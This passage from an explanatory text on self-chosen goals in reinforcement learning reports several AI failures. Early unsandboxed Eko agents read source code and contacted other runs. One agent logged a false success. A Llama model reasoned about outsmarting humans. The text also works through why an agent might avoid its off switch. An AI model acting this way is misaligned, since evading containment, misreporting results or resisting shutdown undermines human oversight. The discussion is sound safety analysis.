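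Åström and colleagues attribute some of this instability to the agent treating all goals as equally important. Its average success rate across goals can therefore rise while its success at any one goal swings widely. Someone who cares about one particular task may find the agent unreliable at it.

### Choosing what to practise

The simplest generator picks goals at random, but many of them will be impossible or already easy. Another option is to favour rarely visited states. A third is to favour goals that the agent reaches some of the time, because it has little to learn from goals it always reaches and cannot yet learn from those it never reaches. Åström and colleagues gave each region of the state space a weight for this purpose:

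$$w_S = \frac{1}{\bigl(|p_s - p_{\text{target}}| + \epsilon\bigr)^n}.$$

Here p_s is the agent's success rate at goals in that region, p_target is the success rate the designers consider most useful, ε is 0.01, and n sets how strongly the generator favours goals with success rates near the target. With a target of 50% and n = 1, a region with a 50% success rate has a weight of 100. The weight falls to about 2.4 at a success rate of 90% and 2.0 at zero.

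This rule did worse than the other two in Frozen Lake, where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Even a perfect policy fails at some goals there. If the best achievable success rate for a goal is near the target, the generator keeps choosing that goal even when the agent has nothing left to learn.

Learning progress avoids this trap by measuring how the success rate changes instead of how high it is. A simple version is

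$$LP(g) = |p_{\text{recent}}(g) - p_{\text{earlier}}(g)|.$$

If the robot's success rate at closing the door rises from 20% to 45%, its learning progress on that goal is 0.25. If the success rate on a goal stays at 50% because the outcome is random, learning progress is 0 and the generator stops choosing that goal. Because learning progress is the absolute change in success rate, the generator also returns to skills that the agent is forgetting.

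The drawback is noise. If the agent estimates each success rate from ten attempts, a goal whose true success rate stays at 50% will typically appear to change by about 20 percentage points through luck alone. More attempts give better estimates, but the agent has to use them on goals that may turn out to be useless.

Recent work also questions what counts as difficult. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, argues that an agent bound for unfamiliar tasks should train on goals it can reach after some practice, whether or not it reaches them immediately. His system, ULEE, gives the agent several attempts in a row, H in total, and counts only the last K of them:

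$$d(g) = 1 - \frac{\text{successes in the last } K \text{ attempts}}{K}.$$

Suppose the robot fails to open a stiff drawer three times and then succeeds twice. The goal looks impossible based on the first attempt, but its difficulty is 0 based on the last two, so the generator can set a harder goal.

Measuring this for every possible goal would take too long, so ULEE trains a neural network to predict it. A separate "goal-search" policy explores each world for states that the network predicts will be difficult, and the system picks at random among those within a set range of difficulty. The main policy is not given its goal, so it has to infer it from the rewards and use what it learned in its next attempt.

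Pappalardo tested ULEE in grid worlds with several rooms, where the agent sees only a small area around itself and may have to discover hidden rules. The pre-trained agent explored and adapted to new tasks better than agents trained from scratch, to develop diverse skills, or with other ways of choosing goals.

### Alice and Bob

In asymmetric self-play, a second agent generates the goals. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train a simulated robot arm to arrange objects on a table (*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, 2021). One agent, Alice, moves the objects for a fixed number of steps. The final arrangement becomes the goal for the other agent, Bob, who starts from the same initial state as Alice. Each game has up to five goals.

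Bob receives 1 point for each object in the right position, loses the point if he moves it away again, and gets 5 more when everything is in place. Alice receives 5 points if Bob fails and nothing if he succeeds. She also earns 1 point for a valid goal, meaning that she moved something and dropped nothing off the table, and loses 3 if an object ends up outside a marked area. If Bob's chance of success is p, a valid goal inside the area earns Alice on average

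$$1 + 5(1 - p).$$

Alice earns 5 points on average when Bob succeeds 20% of the time and 1.5 when he succeeds 90% of the time. She does best when Bob always fails, so her reward alone doesn't lead to goals of intermediate difficulty. But she has the same robot arm as Bob, so every goal has at least one solution. When Bob fails, his training includes imitating Alice's moves, which makes him less likely to fail at the same goal again. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) points out that designers can also penalise Alice for kinds of goals they do not want.

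Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking blocks. Bob learned all four, although they had set none of them as training tasks. They also trained other agents directly on these tasks. This failed completely without a planned order of difficulty. Even with all the hand-designed orderings combined, the agent could not pick up or stack blocks, although the researchers had spent considerable time improving these comparison agents.

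Alice also found goals that the researchers had not thought of, such as building a tower and steadying it with a joint of the arm. In a larger experiment with up to ten objects of many shapes, Bob learned to do tasks such as setting a table, but had trouble with rolling balls and with stacks of more than three blocks.

When the researchers trained Bob without having it imitate Alice, it failed every test. The training still needed demonstrations, but Alice provided them instead of a human expert. The method also needs a simulator that can return every object to its starting place for Bob's turn. On a real table, a person or another machine would have to do this.

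### Absolute Zero

A language model can set itself problems in a similar way. Companies often train these models on questions whose answers a computer can check, but people have to collect the questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both invent coding problems and solve them.

Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. Take a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results. The input [1, 2, 3] gives the output 12. From these, the system can make three kinds of puzzles:

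- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [6] would be as good an answer as [1, 2, 3].
- Induction: given several inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The system checks the answer on examples that it has held back.

For the first two kinds, the model proposes a program and an input. The system runs the program to get the output and rejects it if it crashes, uses a banned software package, or gives different outputs on two runs. The model then attempts the puzzle several times and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, with penalties for wrong answers and bad formatting. Its reward for proposing the puzzle depends on its average success rate, r̄:

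$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the model attempts each puzzle eight times, the reward is 0.875 for a puzzle it solves once, 0.5 for one it solves four times, and zero for one it always or never solves. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to puzzles that the model solves only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

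In the general framework, the reward is how much the model is expected to improve by training on the puzzle, which is close to learning progress. The formula substitutes the current success rate, which is easier to compute. The two can differ, because a puzzle that the model occasionally solves by a lucky guess earns a high reward even if the model learns nothing from it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard benchmarks in coding and mathematics. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model in their tests, trained on 57,000 examples collected by people, scored 48.6. The self-taught model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. This was still well below the 45.8 scored by a model trained on 484,000 human-collected examples.

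Bigger models gained more, with 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and about 13 at 14 billion. With Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, Absolute Zero added only 3.2 points, while training on human-collected questions added 4.5.

Learning to invent good puzzles accounted for about a fifth of the improvement, and practising on self-made puzzles accounted for the rest. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version that invented puzzles on request but received no reward for inventing good ones. It scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system and 39.8 for the same model before training.

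During training, the Llama model occasionally produced reasoning that worried the researchers. In the example they published, which they called an "uh-oh moment", the model planned an extremely convoluted program to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

The passage is weak evidence that the model had acquired a hostile goal. The researchers' prompt had asked for a puzzle that requires deep reasoning, to be given to a "test subject" as an IQ test, and the reward favoured puzzles that the solver usually failed. The model may only have been exaggerating its instructions. But the automatic checks examined only the program and the answer, so they would have missed any hostile plan in the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that their method reduces the human work of preparing tasks but still needs oversight, and they acknowledge that they did not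 address how to manage such a system safely.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports later tests in which a model trained with Absolute Zero gave safe responses 63.5% of the time, less often than before training. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates examples instead of learning from rewards, did worse, at 52.25%. The researchers doubt that bad training data caused the decline. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, so letting the model choose its own tasks is probably not the main cause.

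### CARL and self-organising patterns

Self-chosen goals have also become a way to experiment on systems that people do not fully understand. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, trained an agent called CARL to work with Lenia, a simulated world in which lifelike patterns form and move. Lenia is a grid of cells with values between 0 and 1. At each step, a cell's value changes according to u, a weighted sum of the values around it:

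$$\phi(u) = 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

A cell grows fastest when u equals μ, and σ sets how far u can be from μ before the cell starts to shrink. Some patterns, called solitons, hold together as they move across the grid. They are sensitive to disturbance, and the same kind of random patch can rotate a soliton, dissolve it, or turn it into a different one.

CARL samples a goal at the start of each episode. At every step, it observes the grid and can make small local changes to reach that goal. Cvjetko and colleagues report that, across many versions of Lenia's rules, CARL discovered stable solitons more often than simpler search methods did. It also learned to steer existing solitons with few interventions.

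People could then choose the direction and guide a soliton through a maze, while the trained agent worked out which cells to change. Switching from self-set goals to human instructions was easy here because people could express goals in the same form as the goal generator. It would be harder if an agent had learned goals that people had no description for.

### Thirteen agents on an island

An agent can also set itself goals without any reinforcement learning. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT gave a coding assistant control of a body on a simulated island and assigned it no task. They called the agent Eko and ran 13 copies for 30 hours each, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

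The island has hills, a tall pillar called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko receives text descriptions of these and can move, jump, stop, pick things up, place them and throw them. Every hour, the system restores the island and clears the assistant's working context. Only Eko's own files survive. One records what happened, and another holds techniques and beliefs about the world.

The agents had some direction. Each one had a file called SOUL.md that described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

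The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew patterns with cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Although they started identically, their histories differed widely. One agent laid out a new figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours. Others tested the island's physics or sometimes did nothing.

Cloos and colleagues compare this with accounts of play in animals and people. They point to invented rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agents readily changed or dropped. They leave open whether the agents experienced anything like fun.

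Five agents without the curiosity file, SOUL.md, and with a shorter system prompt did not take up a clearly different range of activities. Changing the underlying model had a larger effect. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, even with the curiosity file. Much of Eko's behaviour therefore seems to come from how Anthropic trained the model.

An agent can misjudge its own success. In one episode, an agent wrote a program to juggle two blocks, recorded ten successful cycles and built a monument to mark them. It then ran 50 cycles, and the program reported that all had succeeded in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The program had been catching most blocks immediately after releasing them. The agent noticed the contradiction, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, but it had already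 stored the first false success in its memory.

#### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four set tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents whose memory files were blank.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers five blocks high | 62% built more than two; the most was 16 | 15% built more than two; the most was 6 |
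| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar scores; every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two of the five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to know that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes. The designers hid this trick for the agents to find, so the first test depends heavily on one discovery.

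The agents learned through written notes rather than reinforcement learning, since no reward adjusted a policy and the model's weights never changed. Experienced agents differed from new ones only in their memory files, so the researchers could delete sentences from those files to test what an agent had learned. When they removed every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same.

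Six agents found a technique that the designers did not know about. A block thrown in mid-jump also gains the speed of the jump, so it flies much higher. An AI coding tool had added this rule, unasked, when it wrote the island's software. With the technique deleted from its notes, one agent took 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it placed more objects there in the other test, probably because it went back to carrying them, which was slower but more reliable.

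False beliefs persisted in the same way. One agent had noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this belief significantly increased the height of its tallest tower. Another agent had recorded as "verified" that jumping barely lifted it off the ground, and advised its future self not to try climbing. It never got onto a raised platform, although the other agents did so by jumping.

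These edits are strong evidence that the notes caused the changes in performance, at least in the three agents the researchers edited. The comparison with new agents shows that 30 hours on the island helped, but not whether choosing their own activities helped the agents more than being given tasks would have. Testing that would require a group that spent 30 hours on assigned practice.

Some errors are easier to find in readable notes than in a network's weights, but readable notes do not make an agent safe. *SEABench* (2026) tested agents that update themselves without changing their weights, under conditions designed to provoke failures. The updated agents completed 47.2% of their tasks, compared with 35.7% for those that had not updated. In 3,435 attempts each, the updated agents had 1,105 safety failures and the others had 833.

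### The choices people still made

In each of these systems, the designers decided what kind of world the agent would explore and what it could do there, and most also decided what counted as success.

| System | World | Scoring signal | Character or instructions | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | A table, a robot arm and a supply of objects | Distance from the goal; points for Alice when Bob fails | None | A simulator |
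| ULEE | Grid worlds with rooms and rules | Whether the state matches the goal; a preferred range of difficulty | None | A simulator |
| Absolute Zero | Python programs, three kinds of puzzles and one starter program | Python's check of each answer; a formula for difficulty | Prompts asking for hard, original puzzles | A list of banned software packages |
| CARL | Lenia and the changes CARL may make to it | A reward for reaching the sampled goal | None | A simulator |
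| Eko | The island, its objects and six actions | None during the 30 hours; four scored tests afterwards | A curious character and messages to continue | A sandbox without internet access |

The scoring signal can reflect a judgement about what is worth learning even when it specifies no task. In ULEE, Pappalardo had to choose which features of a state define a goal. One version used the number of objects of each kind, and another used the exact arrangement of the grid. The first encourages an agent to transform objects, while the second also gives it credit for moving them. Pappalardo acknowledges that this choice influences which behaviours the agent treats as worth mastering.

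Containment mattered most for Eko, which could use a computer's command line. In early runs without a sandbox, some agents read the island's source code or found other agents' runs and started interacting with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment and wrote notes about what it was testing. Nobody had told them to do any of this, and an agent with no assigned task has no obvious reason to explore only the environment its designers had in mind.

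Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and could weaken the oversight that keeps agents under control. They call for "safe playgrounds", where an agent can explore without causing harm and people can record and inspect what it does. They argue that a car on a public road or a robot in a factory should not improvise. They recommend extra monitoring and containment during play, and want researchers to develop play alongside existing safety methods, so that an agent can explore when the setting is suitable and strictly follow instructions when it is not.

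## How a self-chosen sub-goal can go wrong

An agent that finds its own sub-goals can pick bad ones even when people have written the main reward correctly. Researchers distinguish terminal goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they lead to something else. For the parcel robot, having the parcel is a terminal goal and having the key is an instrumental one.

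The robot may start to treat the key as an end in itself, or aim for a situation it cannot bring about. If it seeks novelty, it may get stuck watching something random. It may also adopt a sub-goal that helps with almost any task, such as staying switched on, and so come into conflict with the people in charge of it.

### When a means becomes an end

In the earlier example of specification gaming, the robot kept dropping the key and picking it up again because a person had added a reward for the pick-up. The same loop can arise if the agent adds the reward itself after discovering that keys are useful. Suppose the parcel is worth 10 points, each pick-up is worth 1 point and the discount rate is 0.99. Counting from the first pick-up, going straight on to the parcel has a return of 1 + 10 × 0.99¹², or about 9.9. The loop has a return of

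$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.$$

The loop is worth about five times as much as the delivery, although picking up the key once earns only a tenth as much as delivering the parcel. Delivering is better only if the reward for the key is below 0.18. At a discount rate of 0.9, that threshold would be 0.66. Agents that give more weight to the distant future are therefore easier to trap in the loop, because the repeated rewards add up to more.

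Bagaria and colleagues' agent avoids this particular loop because its internal reward for reaching a sub-goal does not count towards the main task.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight confusion of means with ends can do serious harm. In its three-state example, the agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

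With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal loses 1 point per step, which is the worst possible result. Now suppose that the agent trains on a reward r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V\*, a measure of how good the prospects are from each state:

$$\hat{r} = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V_*.$$

The three states have values of 0, 18.6 and 19.8. If value makes up a tenth of the mixture (β = 0.1), the reward at the instrumental goal rises from −1 to 0.96. Staying there appears to earn 0.96 per step, compared with 0.21 for the round trip, so the agent stays. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

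They identify two features that make a task vulnerable: states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some state with low reward but good prospects is easy to revisit. The parcel task has both, because delivery ends the attempt but the robot can pick up the key repeatedly.

A system can easily confuse means with ends when it learns its reward from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste or may be thinking of their health. A common training method shows people two short clips of behaviour and assumes that they choose the one with more reward. But people also tend to favour a clip that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, then with enough data the learned reward matches the value function, apart from a constant, so the system treats anything that people see as a useful step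 as an end in itself.

In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to the key, then stayed on the top rung. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, and the agent learned to circle the destination without arriving.

The theorem about small mixtures covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. The ladder shows that something similar does happen, but not how often.

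### Reward shaping

The remedy of subtracting reward for lost progress has had an exact form since 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ(s), which estimates how promising it is. At each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

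Let the potential be 1 when the robot holds the key and 0 when it does not. Picking up the key now earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and dropping it earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The drop comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.99, and the loop earns zero in total.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over an attempt of T steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

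$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Some steps in a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can increase its total by looping. Shaping rewards the change in prospects, so an agent gains nothing by staying in the same state. The mixed reward of Marklund and colleagues lacks this protection because it rewards every step spent in a promising state.

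The potential does not have to be accurate to leave the best policy unchanged, though a poor one can slow learning. This holds even if the potential changes during training, which is useful for an agent that keeps finding new sub-goals. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that processes both images and text supplies the potentials.

The guarantee can fail at the end of an attempt. The next step normally cancels each state's potential, but the last state has no next step, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. If attempts stop after 30 steps, a robot that still holds the key keeps about 0.74 points (0.99³⁰) without delivering anything. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) traces the problem to the agent's ability to influence the state it ends in. The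 usual solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

This solution can mislead an agent that is still learning. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), an agent crosses a grid with lava, and the potential is more negative the further the agent is from the goal. Halfway there, the potential is −0.5. Stepping into the lava ends the attempt and returns the potential to zero, so that step earns a shaping reward of 0.5. A step forward earns at most 0.12. Over a whole attempt, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total from shaping, and the best policy is still to reach the goal. But until the agent has found the goal, it has only the misleading shaping rewards to learn from.

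Adding 1 to every potential except those of final states would change the 0.5 for the lava to −0.5 and leave the step forward at about 0.11. The two versions are equivalent in theory, so the guarantee doesn't help a designer choose the better one.

Some attempts to extend the guarantee have failed. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that the conversion could still change the best policy. They proposed reducing the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

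Even when shaping works perfectly, it preserves only the best policy for the main reward, so in the boat race, staying in the lagoon would still have earned the most reward.

### Sub-goals that cannot be reached

Some agents plan by using a generative model to propose future states to aim for. Just as a language model can produce false statements, this model sometimes proposes states that cannot occur. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain et al., 2024) studies what happens when an agent treats these states as reachable.

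In one grid game, an agent has to collect a sword and a shield, avoid lava, and then defeat a monster. The model that proposes the agent's sub-goals may suggest a state that can never occur in the game, such as a board with no agent on it, or one that was possible earlier but no longer is. For example, an agent that already has both items may plan a route through a state in which it has neither. The plan looks like a good way to reach the monster, but the agent can't carry it out because it cannot put either item down.

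The remedy is to add a part, the evaluator, that estimates how many steps the agent will need to reach a target. If D(s, g) is the number of steps from state s to target g, the evaluator adjusts its estimate after each step according to the rule

$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g),$$

where s′ is the next state. D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ meets the target, and infinite if the attempt ends there without meeting it. For a target three steps away, the estimates along the route settle at 3, 2 and 1. For an impossible target, no state ever supplies the 0, so each estimate keeps rising to one more than the next.

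The evaluator outputs a probability of reaching the target in each number of steps, up to a maximum of 16 in the experiments. The agent can add these probabilities to get the chance of reaching the target within a given time, and reject the target if that chance is too low.

Reusing failed attempts as examples of how to reach the state where they ended teaches an agent only about reachable goals, so it never learns to recognize impossible ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore drew half of the evaluator's targets from the same attempt, a quarter from other attempts at the same task, and a quarter from the generative model. For example, an attempt in which the agent took the sword first can be paired with a target from one in which it took the shield first. Once the agent holds the sword, it cannot reach a state with only the shield.

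In one experiment, about 3% of the proposed states were impossible in any game, and about 5% were out of reach from where the agent stood. The chance of at least one error grows with the number of sub-goals in a plan. If 8% of proposals are bad and the errors are independent, a chain of five sub-goals has a 34% chance of containing at least one bad one.

Zhao and colleagues added the evaluator to several existing agents. Two agents that choose sub-goals as they act then made fewer plans with impossible targets and did better on new tasks. A third, which uses imagined steps to update its value function, also improved when it could reject the impossible ones. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes blind trust in impossible targets as a common failure and a safety risk in planning agents.

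The experiments used small grid worlds in which a computer could work out exactly which states were reachable. The evaluator also measures what the agent can reach with its current policy. This is sensible for an agent that has to act now, but an agent choosing what to practise might reject a skill because it has not learned it yet. The evaluator checks only whether the agent can reach a sub-goal, so it would accept a robot's sub-goal of getting through a door by breaking it, even if nobody wanted the robot to do that.

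### The noisy TV

Curiosity is a common intrinsic reward. The agent learns to predict what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error. When it first pushes a door, its prediction is poor and the reward is high. As it learns how doors move, the error and the reward shrink, and the agent goes elsewhere.

A curiosity reward based on prediction error causes problems when the error cannot shrink. If a television shows black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error, which is the curiosity reward, is always 0.25. An agent that watches forever at a discount rate of 0.99 has a return of 25, more than the 10 points for the parcel. Multiplying the curiosity reward by 0.01 reduces the return from watching to 0.25, but that helps only once the agent has found the parcel.

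*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a maze of nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. With curiosity added, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time. But when the researchers put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, it learned drastically more slowly.

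*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the result as an agent that learns to change channels forever instead of moving. The original account is milder, since some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues add that a predictable event has the same effect as true randomness if the agent cannot see its cause or has too simple a model to learn the pattern.

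Random novelty could affect sub-goals as well as rewards. Bagaria and colleagues' agent creates an option when novelty spikes. A screen of random images might produce a long series of spikes, and the agent would create a useless option for each one.

One early attempt to solve the problem had the agent predict only those features of the world that its actions could affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails when the agent has the TV's remote control, because its actions then affect what is on the screen.

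Another idea, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error. This is similar to choosing goals by learning progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network to estimate the error that the agent's model would have made before its latest update, and compare it with the error now:

$$r = \mathbb{E}[\log(\text{error before})] - \log(\text{error now}).$$

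If the error on the door falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is about 0.69. The error on the television stays at 0.25, so on average the reward is 0.

Hou and colleagues compared their method with others in Mountain Car, a hill-climbing task. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Adding this noise reduced the share of possible states covered from 91% to 13% for the method that predicts only controllable features, and from 77% to 67% for their own method.

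In the same comparison, however, four of the six rival methods explored more when there was no noise. With noise, the best rival covered 61%, and the results varied so much across the five runs that the difference may not be real. Rewarding improvement seems to protect well against noise but not to be the best way to explore a predictable world.

Measuring improvement from one update to the next is unreliable because a single observation may be unusually easy or hard to predict. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a separate network to estimate the error that will remain after training, and subtract that estimate from the current error. This network can learn faster than the main model because it only has to learn how hard something is to predict, not what will happen. In their grid world, the method produced a more accurate model than rewards based on raw error or visit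 counts did.

Giving the agent a specific goal makes it somewhat less distractible. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), a noisy television reduced the success rate of a goal-directed agent by about 8% and that of a novelty-seeking agent by 11%. The novelty-seeker spent two to four times as long in the room with the television, even after it had found the goal.

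Filtering out noise may not be enough. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with a display of random digits and colours and an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then the display goes dark. Playing keeps the display on and leaves the question open. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so playing teaches it nothing that inspecting would not.

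An agent that maximises prediction error nevertheless always chooses play, whatever the discount rate. Viteri and colleagues prove similar failures for certain rewards based on visit counts, control over the future or information gained. These failures occur even under the best possible policy for each reward, so a better learning algorithm would not prevent them. Viteri and colleagues also identify rewards that avoid the problem, including the undiscounted total of information gained when the number of possible worlds is finite.

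### Sub-goals that serve almost any goal

The parcel robot can't fetch anything if somebody switches it off. The same is true of a robot that cleans floors or one that waters plants. The instrumental convergence argument holds that agents with very different terminal goals will therefore adopt some of the same instrumental ones. Stephen Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a more general form in 2012. It has four premises:

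1. The agent is goal-directed, meaning that it behaves much as it would if it were maximising some objective.
2. Some means improve the chances of success for a wide range of objectives. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, better technology and more resources.
3. The agent is capable enough to recognise these means and has some way of securing them.
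4. Nothing in its objective or its situation makes securing them cost more than it gains.

If all four premises hold, the agent will tend to protect its own operation whatever its terminal goal, even if it has no fear of death or hostility to people. Omohundro's example is a chess robot that resists being turned off because it cannot win games while it is off. The fourth premise reflects his qualification, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), that the tendencies will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

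Even a small chance of being switched off can give the parcel robot an incentive to avoid its off switch. With the key in its gripper and 12 steps to go, the direct route is worth 10 × 0.99¹², or 8.9 points. A detour that keeps the robot away from the switch adds five steps and reduces this to 8.4. If the robot gets nothing when it is switched off, the detour is the better choice once the chance of that happening on the direct route exceeds about 5%.

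#### A theorem about most reward functions

In 2021, Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the second premise: in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open.

Suppose the robot can switch itself off now, or stay on and later settle in one of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. In 6 of them, being off has the highest reward, and in the other 18 a room does. Staying on is therefore optimal in three quarters of these assignments, simply because it leads to more outcomes. With 99 rooms, it would be optimal in 99% of them.

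This count treats all reward functions as equally likely, but the rewards people write and the goals training produces are not random. Someone could deliberately choose one of the 6 arrangements in which being off is best. Also, the theorem is about optimal policies, which trained agents rarely have.

Krakovna and Kramár tried to narrow this gap in 2023. They considered only goals that fit what the agent experienced in training, and argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument still assumes that training gives the agent a goal, and they did not test it on a trained agent.

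#### Objections

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes how much follows from the second premise. According to Clark, Gallow's analysis shows that an agent with randomly chosen desires is somewhat more likely to preserve those desires and to make choices that leave it more options later. But these are only biases, and their strength depends on how one picks the desires. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, and concludes that we should give no better than even odds that the agent's choices will help it survive.

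Clark replies that the argument doesn't need random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent is less likely to achieve it if it is shut down early, as with the parcel robot. This seems right for such goals, but it shows only that the agent has some incentive to avoid shutdown. Clark concedes that we cannot predict what an agent will do without knowing how strong that incentive is.

Another objection is that an agent may have a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of helping people by 1 point and a 40% chance of harming them by 1 point. Going ahead is worth 0.2 points on average. If a person who knows whether the plan would do harm can stop it in that case, the average rises to 0.6, so the agent does better by leaving the off switch alone.

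This benefit depends on the agent's uncertainty and on the person's judgement. If the agent is sure the plan is good, it has nothing to learn from being stopped, and any chance that the person is wrong counts as a loss. Clark therefore limits the argument to agents that regard their goals as settled and see no value in correction. How many AI systems fit this description is disputed.

Designers might also make the first premise false by giving agents incomplete preferences, as Elliott Thornley has proposed. For some pairs of outcomes, such an agent neither prefers one nor regards the two as equally good. Clark accepts that the argument does not apply to an agent like this.

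#### Evidence from trained agents

Agents can learn to stay alive in a simple sense without any reward for survival. Burda and colleagues trained curiosity-driven agents on video games, and the agents avoided dying because death sent them back to the start, which they had seen many times and could predict well. Survival was a means to new experience. But the agents did not need to understand shutdown, and no person was trying to stop them.

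An agent that confuses means with ends might also resist shutdown, for a different reason than the one Omohundro gives. Marklund and colleagues imagine people who want an agent to shut itself down and so give feedback that rewards steps toward shutdown. If the agent treats these steps as ends, it may stay on so that it can keep taking them. They offer this as a possibility and have not observed it.

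According to Clark, researchers do not yet know whether the most advanced AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's models sometimes took unapproved steps during ordinary tasks, with minimal real-world impact. None of the four kinds of behaviour it lists is resistance to shutdown.

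## When the agent learns a goal nobody intended

An agent with a badly chosen sub-goal may still be working towards the reward that people wrote. Training can also give an agent the wrong main goal, even if the reward was correct at every step. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and in a new situation the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. The parcel robot, for example, learned to go to the far corner because the parcel was always there in training, so it still drives there when somebody leaves the parcel by the window.

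The far corner is an example of a proxy goal, a goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

### How it differs from other failures

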